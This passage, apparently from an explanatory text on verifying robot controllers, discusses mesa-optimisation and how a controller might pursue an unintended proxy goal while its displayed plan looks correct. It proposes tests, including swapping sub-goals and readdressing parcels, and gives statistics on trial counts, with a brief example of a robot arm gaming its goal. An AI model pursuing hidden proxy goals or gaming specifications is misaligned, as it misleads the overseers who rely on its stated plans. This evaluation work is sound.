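The evidence bears on Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument about mesa-optimisation. Training selects a network because its behaviour earns reward, and one way to earn reward on varied tasks is to search internally for good actions. The network then has some internal standard for what counts as good, which training tests only through behaviour. If doorway A was always the brightest in training, a controller might learn to search for routes to the brightest doorway. Its behaviour would match the sub-goal of reaching doorway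 A until another doorway became brighter. The Sokoban results support the claim that ordinary training can produce internal search, but not the claim that this search can pursue an unintended goal, because these networks planned to get boxes onto targets, as their designers wanted.

A shield that checks every primitive action still works however the controller chose it. The shield does not ensure that the displayed plan describes the controller's behaviour, so an engineer has to test that.

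### Four tests

The first test is to swap the sub-goal. The engineer starts the robot on a square with a given charge and doorway A as its sub-goal, then returns it to exactly the same situation and substitutes doorway D. The robot should go to D. Both doorways must be within reach, because otherwise the robot could fail to arrive even if the sub-goal means what the display shows. The engineer should also swap codes that look the same on the display, for example by starting the robot from the same square with a hundred different codes that all appear as "doorway A". If some of them send the robot to the stairwell, the display omits something in the code that affects where the robot goes.

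Next, hold the sub-goal fixed and change the surroundings. The loan experiment did this by changing only the nationality, which shouldn't have mattered. For the robot, the engineer could change the lighting, put a trolley in the room or readdress the parcel. Readdressing is particularly useful because the sub-goal and the address normally agree:

| Displayed sub-goal | First doorway on the way to the parcel's address | Robot that follows its sub-goal | Robot that follows the address |
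|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Goes to A | Goes to A |
| D | D | Goes to D | Goes to D |
| A | D | Goes to A | Goes to D |
| D | A | Goes to D | Goes to A |

Only the first two rows occur in everyday work, and in both the two robots produce identical logs. Even if the display matched the behaviour perfectly for a year, an observer couldn't tell from that which robot the engineer had built.

The third test compares stated sub-goals with the places the robot reached. It needs no special trials, and it can catch errors that the other tests miss because it covers real working conditions. The comparison should use the robot's measured position, since a learned decoder might make the same mistake in its pictures of the sub-goal and of the place reached. The result should also be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of trips from the starting room go through doorway A, a display stuck on "doorway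 A" would be right 90% of the time. For an agent like Director, which replaces its goals before reaching them, the engineer should measure whether the agent got closer to each goal.

Finally, people should try to predict what the robot will do. They should watch a recording that stops as the robot sets off, then say which doorway it will reach and whether it will pass the stairwell. Only half of them should see the displayed plan. If 70% are right without the plan and 90% with it, the plan helped them predict. If both groups score 90%, the plan may be accurate, but they didn't need it. The stairwell question matters because a sub-goal specifies only an end point, and a controller can reach the correct end point by a route nobody expected, like the robot arm that separated two blocks by knocking one off the table.

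If the swap test exposes hidden differences between codes, the simplest repair is for the planner to send the controller one of four numbers instead of a code, and for the display to show that number's name. The reader then sees everything the sub-goal contains. If the robot fails when someone readdresses the parcel, the engineer can stop giving the controller the address and train it only to reach its sub-goal.

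### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the robot goes to the stated doorway in all of 300 independent trials. If its true rate of mismatches is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials, so reducing the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single mismatch in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

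A mismatch rate of 1% per leg is less reassuring for a whole plan. If mismatches are independent, about 5% of five-leg plans ($1 - 0.99^5$) would contain at least one.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 legs come from 30 runs of ten legs each, and the robot tends to behave the same way throughout a run, the engineer may have only 30 independent observations, in which case the limit is about 9.5%.

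The result applies only to situations like those tested. If the robot works in the dark 2% of the time and the trials match that proportion, about six of the 300 will be in the dark. Six clean trials are compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 39% in the dark. An engineer who cares about that case needs 300 trials in the dark as well, and likewise 300 with closed doors or in unfamiliar rooms if those cases matter. If doorway A is the brightest in every trial with the lights on, those trials cannot reveal that the controller has learned to head for the brightest doorway, however many are run.

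Any further training of the planner or controller makes the old result out of date. Suppose the engineer finds three mismatches, retrains the controller on those cases and repeats the same 300 trials without a failure. The controller was trained on part of the test, so the 1% limit no longer follows and the engineer needs 300 new trials.
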